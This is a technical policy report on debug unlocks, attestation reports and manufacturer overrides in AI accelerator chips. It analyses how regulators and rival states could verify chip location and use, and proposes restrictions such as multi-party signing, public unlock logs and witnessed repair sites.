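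A device can also report an unlock as one of its measurements. NVIDIA's network devices do this through SPDM, a standard for asking a device to prove its identity and describe its state. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 among the devices that support it. SPDM defines a field for a device's mode, which a device can use to report that debugging is on, but NVIDIA uses its own format to report the status of its tokens.

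NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* give two bits each to customer-support tokens, debug-firmware tokens and a third type that NVIDIA abbreviates to FRC. One bit shows whether anyone has applied such a token since the card's last reset, and the other shows whether the token is in use now. Suppose an engineer installs a customer-support token, removes it when the work is done, and later resets the card:

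| Moment | Applied since last reset | In use now | Number in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token in use | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Token removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Card reset | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NVIDIA publishes 0 as the correct value, so a checker that compares the report with NVIDIA's reference file will detect a 3 or a 1. After the reset, the value is 0 again.

The card's firmware also has to be recent enough to include this measurement. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* show that version 1.0.0 of the measurement list had no token status. Version 1.1.0 reserved a place for it, with every bit set to 1, and version 1.2.0 added the status itself. A ConnectX-8 card that uses either older version could pass every comparison without revealing anything about tokens.

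### What "disabled" means for a GPU

A GPU's signed report goes to a verifier, which checks it and produces a shorter result that other software can use. NVIDIA says its results follow RFC 9711, an internet standard for such messages. Lundblade (2025), in *RFC 9711 EAT*, sets out five possible values for a device's debug status:

| Status | Is debugging on now? | Could it have been on since the device started? | Can anyone turn it on later? |
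|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled | Yes | Yes | It is already on |
| Disabled | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Disabled since boot | No | No | Possibly |
| Disabled permanently | No | No | Only the manufacturer |
| Disabled fully and permanently | No | No | Nobody |

The name "disabled permanently" is misleading for a regulator, because the manufacturer can still re-enable debugging on the device. Only "disabled fully and permanently" means that the manufacturer can't.

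NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* and *nvSwitch Claims* list only two debug status values for its GPUs and NVSwitch chips, "enabled" and "disabled". If NVIDIA uses these words as the standard does, "disabled" is the weakest of the standard's four negative answers. A GPU could accurately report "disabled" even if someone had debugged it an hour earlier or NVIDIA could unlock it at any time.

Other buyers of data-centre equipment want this information too. The Open Compute Project, which writes shared hardware standards for large data centres, requires every report under its attestation profile to include debug status, one of only a few mandatory items. A regulator could ask for the same item and specify which of the five values it will accept.

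Attestation may also return no debug status for a GPU. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (2026), the user lripoll96 describes an H100 on Google Cloud that passed attestation after a fresh start but failed after a reboot. The signature and certificates were valid, though one firmware measurement differed from NVIDIA's reference value. The debug status was empty. According to the user, NVIDIA already knew about the empty values.

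The verifier may therefore fill in "disabled" only after everything else matches, rather than reading a separate switch on the chip. This method could still catch an unlock. A forum reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* lists fuses among the things the GPU measures and signs, so an unlock that changed a fuse might cause a mismatch. But a checker would see only that something differed, and an NVIDIA user had to ask what the ninth measurement covers.

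Anyone checking a GPU's attestation evidence depends on NVIDIA for much of the interpretation. NVIDIA supplies the reference values and runs a verification service. Even Intel, which has its own attestation service, sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service.

### Developer mode

NVIDIA's GPUs have another reduced-security state that is easy to confuse with a debug unlock. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that this mode disables JTAG and limits the server's management controller to general information about the card's health. It also turns off the performance counters, which could reveal what a customer's program is doing.

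Programmers need those counters to make their code faster, so NVIDIA offers a developer mode called CC-DevTools that turns them back on. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that data still travels over encrypted paths in this mode, but the slide deck *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* describes the protections as off. Both may be right if the GPU still encrypts data in this mode without guaranteeing that it stays secret.

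NVIDIA says in the release notes for its Hopper GPUs that a GPU started in developer mode is clearly identifiable and fails attestation. A customer who never requests an attestation report could still miss it, because a GPU in developer mode is marked as ready automatically. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready.

Nertney and Mandakolathur don't say whether JTAG is also off outside confidential mode, or whether a debug token can turn it back on. They also say the mode isn't meant to resist "sophisticated physical attacks." A regulator can't accept that exclusion as easily as a customer who trusts the cloud company can.

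### When unlocking removes the key

Suppose a regulator checks an accelerator by sending it a fresh random number, and that someone has just unlocked the accelerator for debugging. If the device protected its secrets before it opened, the regulator should be able to tell that something has changed. What the regulator receives depends on the design:

| What the device does when it opens | What the regulator receives | What the regulator can conclude |
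|---|---|---|
| Keeps its signing key and sets a debug flag | A valid report with the flag on | The device is unlocked |
| Switches to a different key | A report that doesn't lead back to the maker's signature | The device is unlocked or isn't genuine |
| Loses its key and can't sign | Nothing | The device is unlocked, broken or disconnected |

A debug flag in the attestation report is the clearest way to show that a device is unlocked, but it is also the easiest to undermine. The device still has its real key, so the regulator has to trust that the person with the debugger can't copy the key or make the device sign a report with the flag off. If the device switches to a different key when it is unlocked, the regulator learns less about what happened, but the person with the debugger has nothing valuable to misuse. Caliptra reports a debug flag and also switches keys.

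*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of Caliptra by the security firm NCC Group. One objective was to ensure that certificates from a chip under debug don't lead back to the identity its vendor signed. None of the 26 findings showed a failure to meet that objective. However, the reviewers found that a command for filling memory with zeros didn't always do so, and that the code left memory uncleared after some errors. The project fixed both problems. Caliptra's seed is cleared before debugging by hardware rather than by this code, but the findings show why reviewers should test that secrets have been erased.

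The token status and the firmware hash should both show when a ConnectX card is running debug firmware. The hash is useful if the debug firmware can change the status bits, because an earlier stage may have measured the firmware before it ran. NVIDIA doesn't explain which part of the card writes the token status, so a reviewer would have to find out.

The regulator also has to treat it as a warning when a device stops reporting, because an owner who has unlocked a GPU could disconnect it from the attestation network and blame a fault. Devices that nobody has tampered with fail too, as the H100 on Google Cloud did after every reboot until the user fully stopped and restarted it. A regulator that punished every failure would often punish owners for bugs, so it would need to set a deadline for repairing a device that has stopped reporting and have the right to inspect any device that misses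 it.

### When the signing key leaks first

Suppose the owner gets a copy of the GPU's signing key, perhaps from someone at the factory, before unlocking the GPU. The unlocked GPU may well clear its key or set its debug flag, but the owner can still answer the regulator by using the copied key on an ordinary computer.

DMTF's *SPDM Specification* shows why the regulator's random number doesn't help. In simplified form, the device calculates a signature over the whole exchange, including the random number, and the checker verifies it:

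signature = Sign(private key, exchange)

result = Verify(public key, exchange, signature)

Nothing in the calculation depends on which machine made the signature, so the random number rules out an old recording but not a forgery.

The forger can also choose what the report contains, and so can make it pass every check. NVIDIA publishes reference values so that checkers know what a healthy device should report, and the forger can copy them. The false report then shows approved firmware and no sign of debugging. For a ConnectX card, it would give the token status as 0.

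Revoking the key's certificate would stop the forgeries, and NVIDIA's verification results show whether a certificate has been revoked and why. But someone has to discover the leak first, and a forged report gives no sign of it. The regulator might learn of it from an informant, or from an inspection that finds a GPU in a different state from the one it reports.

If the regulator has a register of every GPU, an owner who wants to hide 1,000 unlocked ones needs 1,000 keys. At the invented figure of $1,000 per repeat extraction used earlier, the keys would cost $1 million, on top of the cost of the laboratory. A thousand H100s cost tens of millions of dollars, so extracting the keys would add only a few percent to the price of the cluster. The protection is much stronger if each extraction costs more than the chip or destroys it.

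A genuine device can also sign a false report without anyone copying its key. Kisliakov and colleagues point out that a well-timed fault could change a flag, such as the one showing whether debugging is on, while firmware reads it. They also found a serious flaw that let another part of the chip interfere with Caliptra's firmware check, so that Caliptra approved a clean copy but ran a malicious one. The developers fixed this flaw as well and strengthened some of the protections against faults.

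### Whether a past unlock leaves a trace

A regulator that receives an honest report today may still want to know whether someone unlocked the device last month. Changes made then could still be in place, or the owner could have used the unlock to exceed a limit and then closed the device again. The designs differ widely in what they record:

| Design | What a later report can show |
|---|---|
| OpenTitan chip in the RMA state | The unlock itself, because the chip can't go back |
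| Caliptra chip after a signed unlock | The normal identity again after a cold start |
| ConnectX-8 or ConnectX-9 card | That someone applied a token, until the next reset |
| NVIDIA GPU | No public record of past debugging |

The owner of a ConnectX card decides when to reset it, and therefore how long evidence of an old debug token lasts. A checker could also erase that evidence by accident. DMTF allows SPDM devices to return measurements they took earlier, and if a card did this, the checker would have to reset it to get new ones.

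Frequent checks narrow the gap. If the regulator requests a report from a device every hour and the token status is always 0, any unlock must have started and ended, with a reset, between two reports. RFC 9711 also defines optional entries for how long a device has been running and how many times it has started. These would show the reset, and the regulator could ask the owner to explain it.

Restarts are common enough that a few extra ones by an owner wouldn't stand out. Meta's Llama 3 training run had almost nine interruptions a day, many of which would have required restarting a machine. An owner would find it harder to explain restarting a thousand machines within an hour.

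Some traces of an unlock might last longer. ConnectX-9 cards report a hash of their hardware configuration, but NVIDIA leaves that hash out of the reference file. A regulator could record each card's hash on delivery and check later for changes, although NVIDIA doesn't say whether an unlock would cause one. NVIDIA's management code also includes a command that erases all of a device's tokens and increases a "ratchet counter". Judging by its name, the counter probably can't be decreased, so it could show that someone had erased tokens if the device included it in its reports.

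NVIDIA's clean-up rule for the GB200 may remove evidence, because management controllers commonly log what happened to a server, and restoring them to their factory state could delete any record of the debugging session. An operator who follows the rule could therefore leave less evidence for an inspector than an operator who ignores it. A regulator could ask operators to copy the logs elsewhere before the reset, but a dishonest operator could alter the copy.

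The signing server is better placed to keep a lasting record, because the owner of the unlocked device may not control the server. A challenge-based token needs a new signature each time, so a complete log would record each device that someone asked to unlock and when. NVIDIA doesn't say whether the server keeps such a log or whether outsiders could see it. The log wouldn't include tokens that someone signed on another computer with a stolen key.

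## Why a manufacturer's override troubles regulators and rival states

A manufacturer that can sign an unlock can reopen parts of a chip that the owner can't. This manufacturer's override is useful for repairs, but it means a regulator has to trust the manufacturer as well as the owner. Foreign customers and rival governments also worry about the override, but for different reasons, and a safeguard that reassures a customer may be useless to a regulator.

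### What a regulator has to believe

Suppose an accelerator reports that it is in Singapore, that it has done a certain amount of computation this month, and that its licence is valid. A regulator can rely on these reports only if it believes that neither the owner nor anyone who can authorise an unlock has altered them. That group includes the maker's staff, contractors with keys, thieves who have copied a key, and any government that can order the maker to sign an unlock.

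Location is the easiest of these claims to check from outside. In ping-based verification, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

greatest distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within about 100 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can do little to make it arrive sooner. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, a distance a signal covers in both directions in about a third of a millisecond. The method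 can usually distinguish countries but not neighbouring data centres, and it doesn't show who is using the chip.

The timing also locates only the machine that holds the signing key. If a smuggler copies the key from a chip in Shanghai to an ordinary computer in Singapore, the replies will arrive on time, but the chip's reported location will be false. An unlock that exposes the key can therefore defeat the location check without altering the timing measurement.

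Workload and licence reports lack even this partial check. A workload report depends on a counter, and the regulator has to trust that nobody has reset it or stopped the firmware that increases it. A licence check compares a signed licence with a clock or a count of work done, and someone with a debugger might change the clock, the count or the result of the comparison. The chip would then sign a false statement, even if its signing key stayed secure.

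### Location reporting, remote disabling and debug unlock

Public arguments about AI chips often use "backdoor" for three quite different powers.

| | Location reporting | Remote disabling | Debug unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Gives evidence of where a chip is | Stops or slows a chip | Lets someone inspect or change a chip |
| What it needs | A signing key and a network connection | A command from outside, or a licence that expires | A token or password, and often physical access |
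| What a customer may fear | Surveillance of its data centres | A shutdown in a political dispute | Theft of data or keys |
| What a regulator may fear | A false location | An owner who blocks the command or bypasses the check | Changes to the counter, the licence check or the report |

A chip can have location reporting, an off-switch or debug access without having the other two. A location report doesn't let anyone turn the chip off, and an off-switch doesn't let anyone read its memory. Debug access, however, may let its user interfere with both of the other functions.

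A manufacturer might not need the debug port to add an off-switch later, because it signs the firmware its customers install and could put a new licence check in an update. Permanently closing the port would therefore leave a suspicious customer with much of its worry. A regulator that secured the update process could still lose control of its licence check through a repair unlock.

### A regulator and a maker in one country

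A regulator's relationship with a chip maker is easiest when both are in the same country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, can question NVIDIA's employees, demand records of unlocks and punish false statements. But NVIDIA sells to the companies that BIS wants to check, and it needs to repair their chips quickly.

BIS will soon rely more on NVIDIA. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies chips' identity and location for BIS audits. NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about six times the number used to train Meta's Llama 3.

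Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA gave no start date for its tracking requirement, no list of covered models and no penalty for companies that refuse. The Fleet Intelligence tool uses server data and communication delays to assess a chip's location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA also advertises cryptographic checks of the GPUs' integrity. The tool's attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News. An H100 can produce signed reports for confidential computing, but apparently doesn't get the same check in this tool.

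NVIDIA supplies the tool, the chips and the reference values for checking the chips. It also says it will keep visiting customers' sites to confirm that products are where they should be, which is a useful check on customers but does little to check NVIDIA. BIS would learn more about an override from its own inspections and from the signing records for debug tokens, which NVIDIA's announcement doesn't mention.

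Dealers are more immediately concerned with getting their customers approved for GPUs. International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would adopt the tool if it helped with this. US rules issued in November require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS wants to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting computers in third countries, and a location report alone can't detect such rentals.

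### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House, led by Bill Huizenga and including Bill Foster, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its supporters want to find chips that smugglers divert to China after a lawful export. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

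The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose the "chip security mechanism". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's definition of that term, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and includes periodic inspections or inventories. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but this requirement doesn't include an off-switch. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner could move incriminating chips before a periodic inspection, and would prefer random or short-notice visits.

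How much the override matters depends on the verification method. An inspector who counts chips in a rack doesn't need their signing keys to be secret, but does need to know that each package contains the right chip. Ping-based checks, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls the bill's toughest option, depend on those keys. For these checks, "reliable verification" would require Commerce to find out who can unlock the chip and what they can access.

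The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

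Foster's account weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for the largest maker, though the association also represents companies with less experience of attestation than NVIDIA. His account doesn't settle whether tracking would work against a determined owner, because a timed, signed reply may be easy to build and still offer no good defense against a copied key. The association's claim that tracking is "untested" is harder to dismiss than its claim that tracking is "infeasible", because a test against cheating owners would have to include the repair and debug paths.

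*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the November programme as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with its chips into China.

The bill was close to passing at the start of December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for it and related bills for the first time. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that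 would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. If the chips enforced such a licence, the law would move from location reporting towards remote disabling.

### A foreign buyer and the maker's government

A foreign buyer may trust that NVIDIA wants satisfied customers and still fear that the US government will order the company to track, disable or unlock its chips.

China's government raised this fear publicly on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip and submit supporting documents. NVIDIA had designed the H20 to comply with US limits on sales to China. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no technical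 evidence that the H20 had tracking or remote shutdown features.

NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a post the following week, it argued against building such features at all. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company as writing that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too.

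The post's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government promoted in 1993. Two government agencies were each to hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could listen to calls. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could defeat this. Each chip sent a data field that identified its key to investigators. Because a checksum of only 16 bits protected the field, a user could try false fields until the receiving chip accepted one. The example supports NVIDIA's warning about official access, and it also shows regulators that the users a mechanism is meant to monitor may be able to defeat it.

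NVIDIA's denials don't rule out a repair unlock. A debug token that works only when someone is at the machine doesn't give remote access, and one described in a company's manuals isn't secret. NVIDIA hasn't said what such a token unlocks on a GPU, and its 2025 statements could be accurate even if the company can unlock an H20 in its own laboratory. Beijing asked about tracking and shutdown, so even a full answer wouldn't have covered debugging.

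A careful buyer can limit some of these powers without NVIDIA's help by keeping its chips off the internet, which blocks location pings and shutdown commands, and by guarding the connectors that a debugger needs. Neither precaution helps if the chip needs regular licence renewals from the maker to keep working. Sending a chip out for repair also exposes the buyer, who then depends on whatever the chip erases before the maker opens it.

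Isolating the chips protects the buyer but also prevents the US government from learning where they are. An American official may sincerely suspect that an unresponsive chip was smuggled, while its owner may have disconnected it only to avoid American surveillance.

China has continued to oppose the Chip Security Act as it has advanced. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the act and two other measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Even if Chinese companies never buy another advanced NVIDIA chip, buyers in other countries will have to decide whether to accept the same features. NVIDIA now requires neoclouds to accept them, but so far only for location.

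### Two rival states

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of AI training runs and to use reports from chips as evidence. Neither can compel the other's chip makers to answer questions, and each has an intelligence service with good reason to help its own side cheat.

If China trains on chips from Huawei, the owner and the maker answer to the same government. The United States would have to assume that Beijing can obtain any unlock token or copied signing key that exists. China would have to assume the same about Washington and the NVIDIA chips in American data centres. Safeguards against theft don't address this, because the maker would be using its own key at its government's request.

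If China used NVIDIA chips, the owner and the maker would be separate parties, which might make American inspectors more confident. But China would have to trust a company under American law not to spy on its data centres or disable them. It would also have to worry about false accusations, because someone with a copy of a chip's signing key could sign a report of a forbidden training run that never took place. A state that did break the agreement could likewise claim that the maker had forged the evidence.

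Petrie and Aarne have worked on a proposal to address this kind of distrust, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. An auditable "guarantee processor" would monitor what an accelerator does and could enforce agreed rules. A secure enclosure around the hardware would respond to tampering. The whole design would be open source, so that a state could inspect it instead of relying on the maker's description. Signed updates could change the rules after deployment.

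An open design removes one reason for suspicion, because rival experts can look for an undisclosed unlock in it. They would still have to trust that the factory built the published design. For example, two chips built from OpenTitan's public code can differ in whether they keep its temporary unlock for test chips. The states could take sample chips apart, but this would reveal little about one altered chip elsewhere in the shipment, and fuses can differ from chip to chip.

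FlexHEG's flexibility also requires trust, because whoever signs updates can change what the hardware permits. If one state can sign updates alone, it has an override, but requiring every party's signature lets any of them block an urgent security fix.

A sealed unit that erases its keys when opened gives good evidence of tampering, but is hard to repair for the same reason. A debug port that reaches inside without breaking the seal would make repairs easier, but would defeat much of the seal's purpose. The parties would have to agree on who may use such a port, or do without it and replace failed units.

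### Does a service unlock amount to a backdoor?

Skorobogatov and Woods count only undocumented access as a backdoor, so a manufacturer's service unlock may or may not be one. Four properties allow a more precise comparison between service unlocks and backdoors: whether the access requires physical contact with the chip, whether it erases secrets first, whether the manufacturer has disclosed it, and whose consent it needs.

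| Access | Physical presence | Erasure | Disclosure | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan's RMA unlock | Needed | Wipes the owner's data, but the root key stays in fuses | Public design | Maker only |
| Caliptra's signed unlock | Needed, unless the board connects the pin to a network | Clears secrets until a cold start | Public procedure, but most levels are up to the integrator | Maker, and whoever controls the pin |
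| Actel's factory test key | Needed | None | Actel told customers that readback was impossible | None from a customer who hadn't set the undisclosed fuse |
| Fudan's card key | A reader close to the card | None | None | None |
| NVIDIA's GPU debug token | Not public | Not public | Device type listed in management code | Not public |

The Actel and Fudan keys can fairly be called backdoors, even if engineers created both for honest testing. The term doesn't fit the two open designs because, although their makers retain real power over chips they have sold, a buyer can read how that power works and the chips protect at least some secrets from it. OpenTitan is weak on owner consent, although the owner has at least chosen to send the chip back.

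In its 2025 post, NVIDIA similarly accepted optional software features under the user's control, such as remotely wiping a lost phone, but objected to comparing them with a hardware kill switch. That distinction is a sensible test for a buyer. Beijing could have used it to ask NVIDIA to list every route into the H20, what each one exposes, and who can open it, which would have been more useful than asking whether the chip had a backdoor.

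Several of these safeguards give a regulator much less protection. Requiring physical presence prevents a manufacturer from unlocking a customer's chip remotely, but it doesn't stop a dishonest owner who has the chip at hand. Requiring the owner's consent doesn't stop an owner who wants the unlock either. Erasing the signing key before the port opens helps, but the owner may still be able to change a counter outside the root of trust and restart the chip with its normal identity.

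A service unlock could therefore pass every test a customer might set and still let an owner deceive a regulator, if the maker believed the owner's request was for a repair. All five rows of the table lack the checker's consent. In a treaty between rival states, the checker would be the other government, so requiring its consent would mean that a maker had to ask that government for permission before repairing a chip.

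## Ways to limit or remove the manufacturer's override

The table compares six ways to restrict an override without requiring a rival government's permission for every repair, which few manufacturers would agree to. Some need new chips, while others mainly change how the manufacturer signs unlocks.

| Restriction | What it stops | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlock after shipment | Stolen tokens, and government orders to sign one | Diagnosis by scan or debug port | Fault injection and malicious firmware updates |
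| Unlocking destroys the chip's keys | Reports signed by an opened chip | The chip's identity, at every unlock | Keys copied earlier, and unreported work on the opened chip |
| The owner must also sign | Unlocking behind the owner's back | Repairs, if the owner loses its key | A dishonest owner |
| Several parties must sign | One stolen key or one bribed signer | Delay, and sometimes too few signers | Signers under the same pressure |
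| Public log of every token | Secret unlocks | Some commercial secrecy | The unlock itself |
| Unlock only at a witnessed site | Unlocking in the owner's own building | Shipping and lost working time | Copied keys and corrupt witnesses |

### Closing the port or destroying the keys

The simplest restriction is to ship chips that nobody can unlock, such as OpenTitan chips in the PROD_END state. On a Caliptra chip, the factory also has to leave out the keys for the signed unlock. A thief then has no token to steal, and a government can't order the maker to sign one.

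The maker can usually still change the chip through signed firmware, so the rules for signing updates have to be as strict as the rules for unlocking.

Such a requirement would also take years to have much effect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Older accelerators would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that.

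A maker that wants to keep some access could have the chip destroy its keys before it unlocks. Caliptra's signed unlock clears only the working copies, and OpenTitan's RMA procedure leaves the root key in the fuses. A stricter chip would burn every remaining bit of the fuses that hold the key, read them back to check, and only then open the debug port. This does little harm when a chip is going back for failure analysis, since it was never going to return to service. But if the chip only needs an hour of debugging, it means losing an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars, or at least sending it back to the factory for a new identity.

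A chip without keys can still compute, so an owner who wants to train a model in secret might want one. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a tampered unit should wipe its secrets and also permanently disable the accelerator, for instance by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. A service unlock could do the same, but the designer would have to keep the test circuits working so that failure analysts could still study the chip.

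### Asking the owner or the checker

A chip that required the owner's consent would store a hash of the owner's public key and accept an unlock only if both the maker and the owner had signed its challenge. This should reassure a foreign buyer, because a government that can give orders to the maker still couldn't unlock the buyer's chips. The requirement wouldn't stop someone from disabling the chips, though. OpenTitan's design, for example, doesn't require the owner's consent to scrap a chip.

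If the owner loses its key or goes bankrupt, nobody can unlock its chips. The manufacturer might want to keep a spare key for such cases, but that would restore the override.

An owner who wants to cheat will consent to an unlock, so a regulator would want the unlock to require its own signature as well. The regulator could sign routinely, without judging whether the repair was necessary, and then stop trusting that chip's reports until it has inspected the chip. However, the regulator could also refuse to sign, and a foreign buyer may fear that its repairs will stall during a trade dispute.

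### Three of five signers

The power to sign can also be split among several parties. Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip accept a firmware update only if k of n authorised parties have signed it. The same rule could apply to unlocks.

Suppose that five parties can sign, that an unlock needs three of them, and that each has a 5% chance of being compromised over some period, independently of the others. An attacker needs three, four or all five:

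P(3 or more) = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

The risk is about 0.12%, against 5% for a single signer. Requiring more signatures makes theft less likely but makes it easier for absences to block a repair. The last column assumes that each signer also has an independent 5% chance of being unavailable:

| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker can unlock | Chance that an honest repair is blocked |
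|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The trouble is the word "independently". A government can order every signer in its territory to cooperate, and one order then compromises them all. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a particular government gives such an order, on top of each signer's own 5% risk. If it controls two of the five signers, its order supplies two signatures, and the attacker needs only one of the other three:

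risk = 0.05 × (1 − 0.95³) + 0.95 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.0082

| Signers the government can order | Risk if there is a 5% chance of an order | Risk once it has given the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.18% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.82% | 14% |
| 3 or more | 5.1% | 100% |

Splitting the key gives almost no protection against a country's government if three signers are in that country. For example, a maker that divides its key among five of its own offices in California is mainly protected against burglary.

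The last column matters most for a treaty, because a state that has decided to cheat will give the order. If the United States and China each controlled two signers and a neutral country had the fifth, either state would need only one more signature, and both would put pressure on the neutral signer. The treaty could instead require at least one signature from each side, but each state could then veto repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need approval from different parties, which would allow such a rule.

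Signers can also all make the same mistake. If an owner falsely reports a fault and sends convincing logs, all five may sign in good faith.

Signing authority can be split in two ways. The chip can require three separate signatures, which anyone reading the design can confirm. Or the signers can each hold a share of one private key and produce a single signature together, which works with a chip that expects only one. But that signature is indistinguishable from one made by a single party that had kept the whole key. The signers for a new chip can generate their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place. With chips already sold, though, the maker has had the whole key for years and can't prove that it deleted every copy.

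### Logging tokens and watching repairs

A regulator can use a public log of unlock tokens to identify which chips to inspect, though the log doesn't prevent any unlock. The signer sends each token to the log, which returns a signed receipt, and the chip rejects any token without one. Major web browsers already apply a similar rule to website certificates.

Such a log usually arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so that outsiders can check that an entry is present and that nobody has removed older ones. Proving that a token is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long, compared with 7,500 bytes for Caliptra's unlock message.

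The chip itself must check that an unlock has been logged, because a thief with a copied signing key has no reason to log anything. Existing chips don't make this check, so a log would record only the unlocks the signer chose to report. The log's operator might also cheat by showing the regulator one version and the chip another. Independent witnesses can make this harder by comparing versions and signing the one they all see, although they could come under the same pressure as the signers.

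Makers would probably object that competitors could use the log to count their failures. To address this, the log could list disguised chip numbers that only the regulator could match to its register.

The strictest option that still allows some repairs is to permit unlocks only at a site where outsiders can watch. Inspectors would check the chip's identity when it arrived, watch the engineers work, and compare its settings with earlier records before it left. In a treaty, both states could send witnesses, though a manufacturer may not want a rival's engineers watching its work.

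A chip can't detect where it is, so the rule depends on the site having the only copy of the unlock key. A device at the site could generate that key in front of the witnesses, before the factory burned the key's hash into new chips. Testing at the site would also miss some faults, such as ASSET InterTech's "no fault found" cases.

### What an outside evaluation covers

A regulator could ask an independent laboratory to check these restrictions instead of relying on the maker's description. Laboratories have checked smartcard chips this way for years under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing products against published security requirements. The *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025), from Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI, sets the requirements for chips in products such as payment cards and passports. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics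 and Thales developed the profile, so the industry had a large part in writing its own rules.

Under the profile, using a chip's test features after delivery must not reveal or alter the data on it, allow anyone to reconstruct its software, or expose enough about its defences to help another attack. The maker can limit what the test features do, their availability, or both. The profile's examples of acceptable locks include fuses and passwords. A certified chip could therefore have a test password that only its maker knows, and a regulator that wanted to rule this out would have to ask which lock the chip uses.

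Evaluators get much more information than the public does. The maker must give them access to the complete design, although they don't have to examine every part of it. The maker must also explain how the design, including any settings made before delivery, stops people from bypassing the lock on the test features. The evaluators then look for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit.

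They also confirm that the maker applies its security measures at the factory. The maker has to track the number of wafers and chips, restrict access to samples and destroy scrap. These rules would help prevent the kind of leak that put Apple's development iPhones in collectors' hands.

Makers can opt for a stricter check. BSI's *Security IC Platform Multi-assurance PP-Configurations* (2025) includes a module on test features that repeats the same limits but adds a formal model and a proof that the model meets its security objectives. This could expose a gap in the maker's reasoning, but it can't show that a password is still secret or that a laser won't flip a critical bit.

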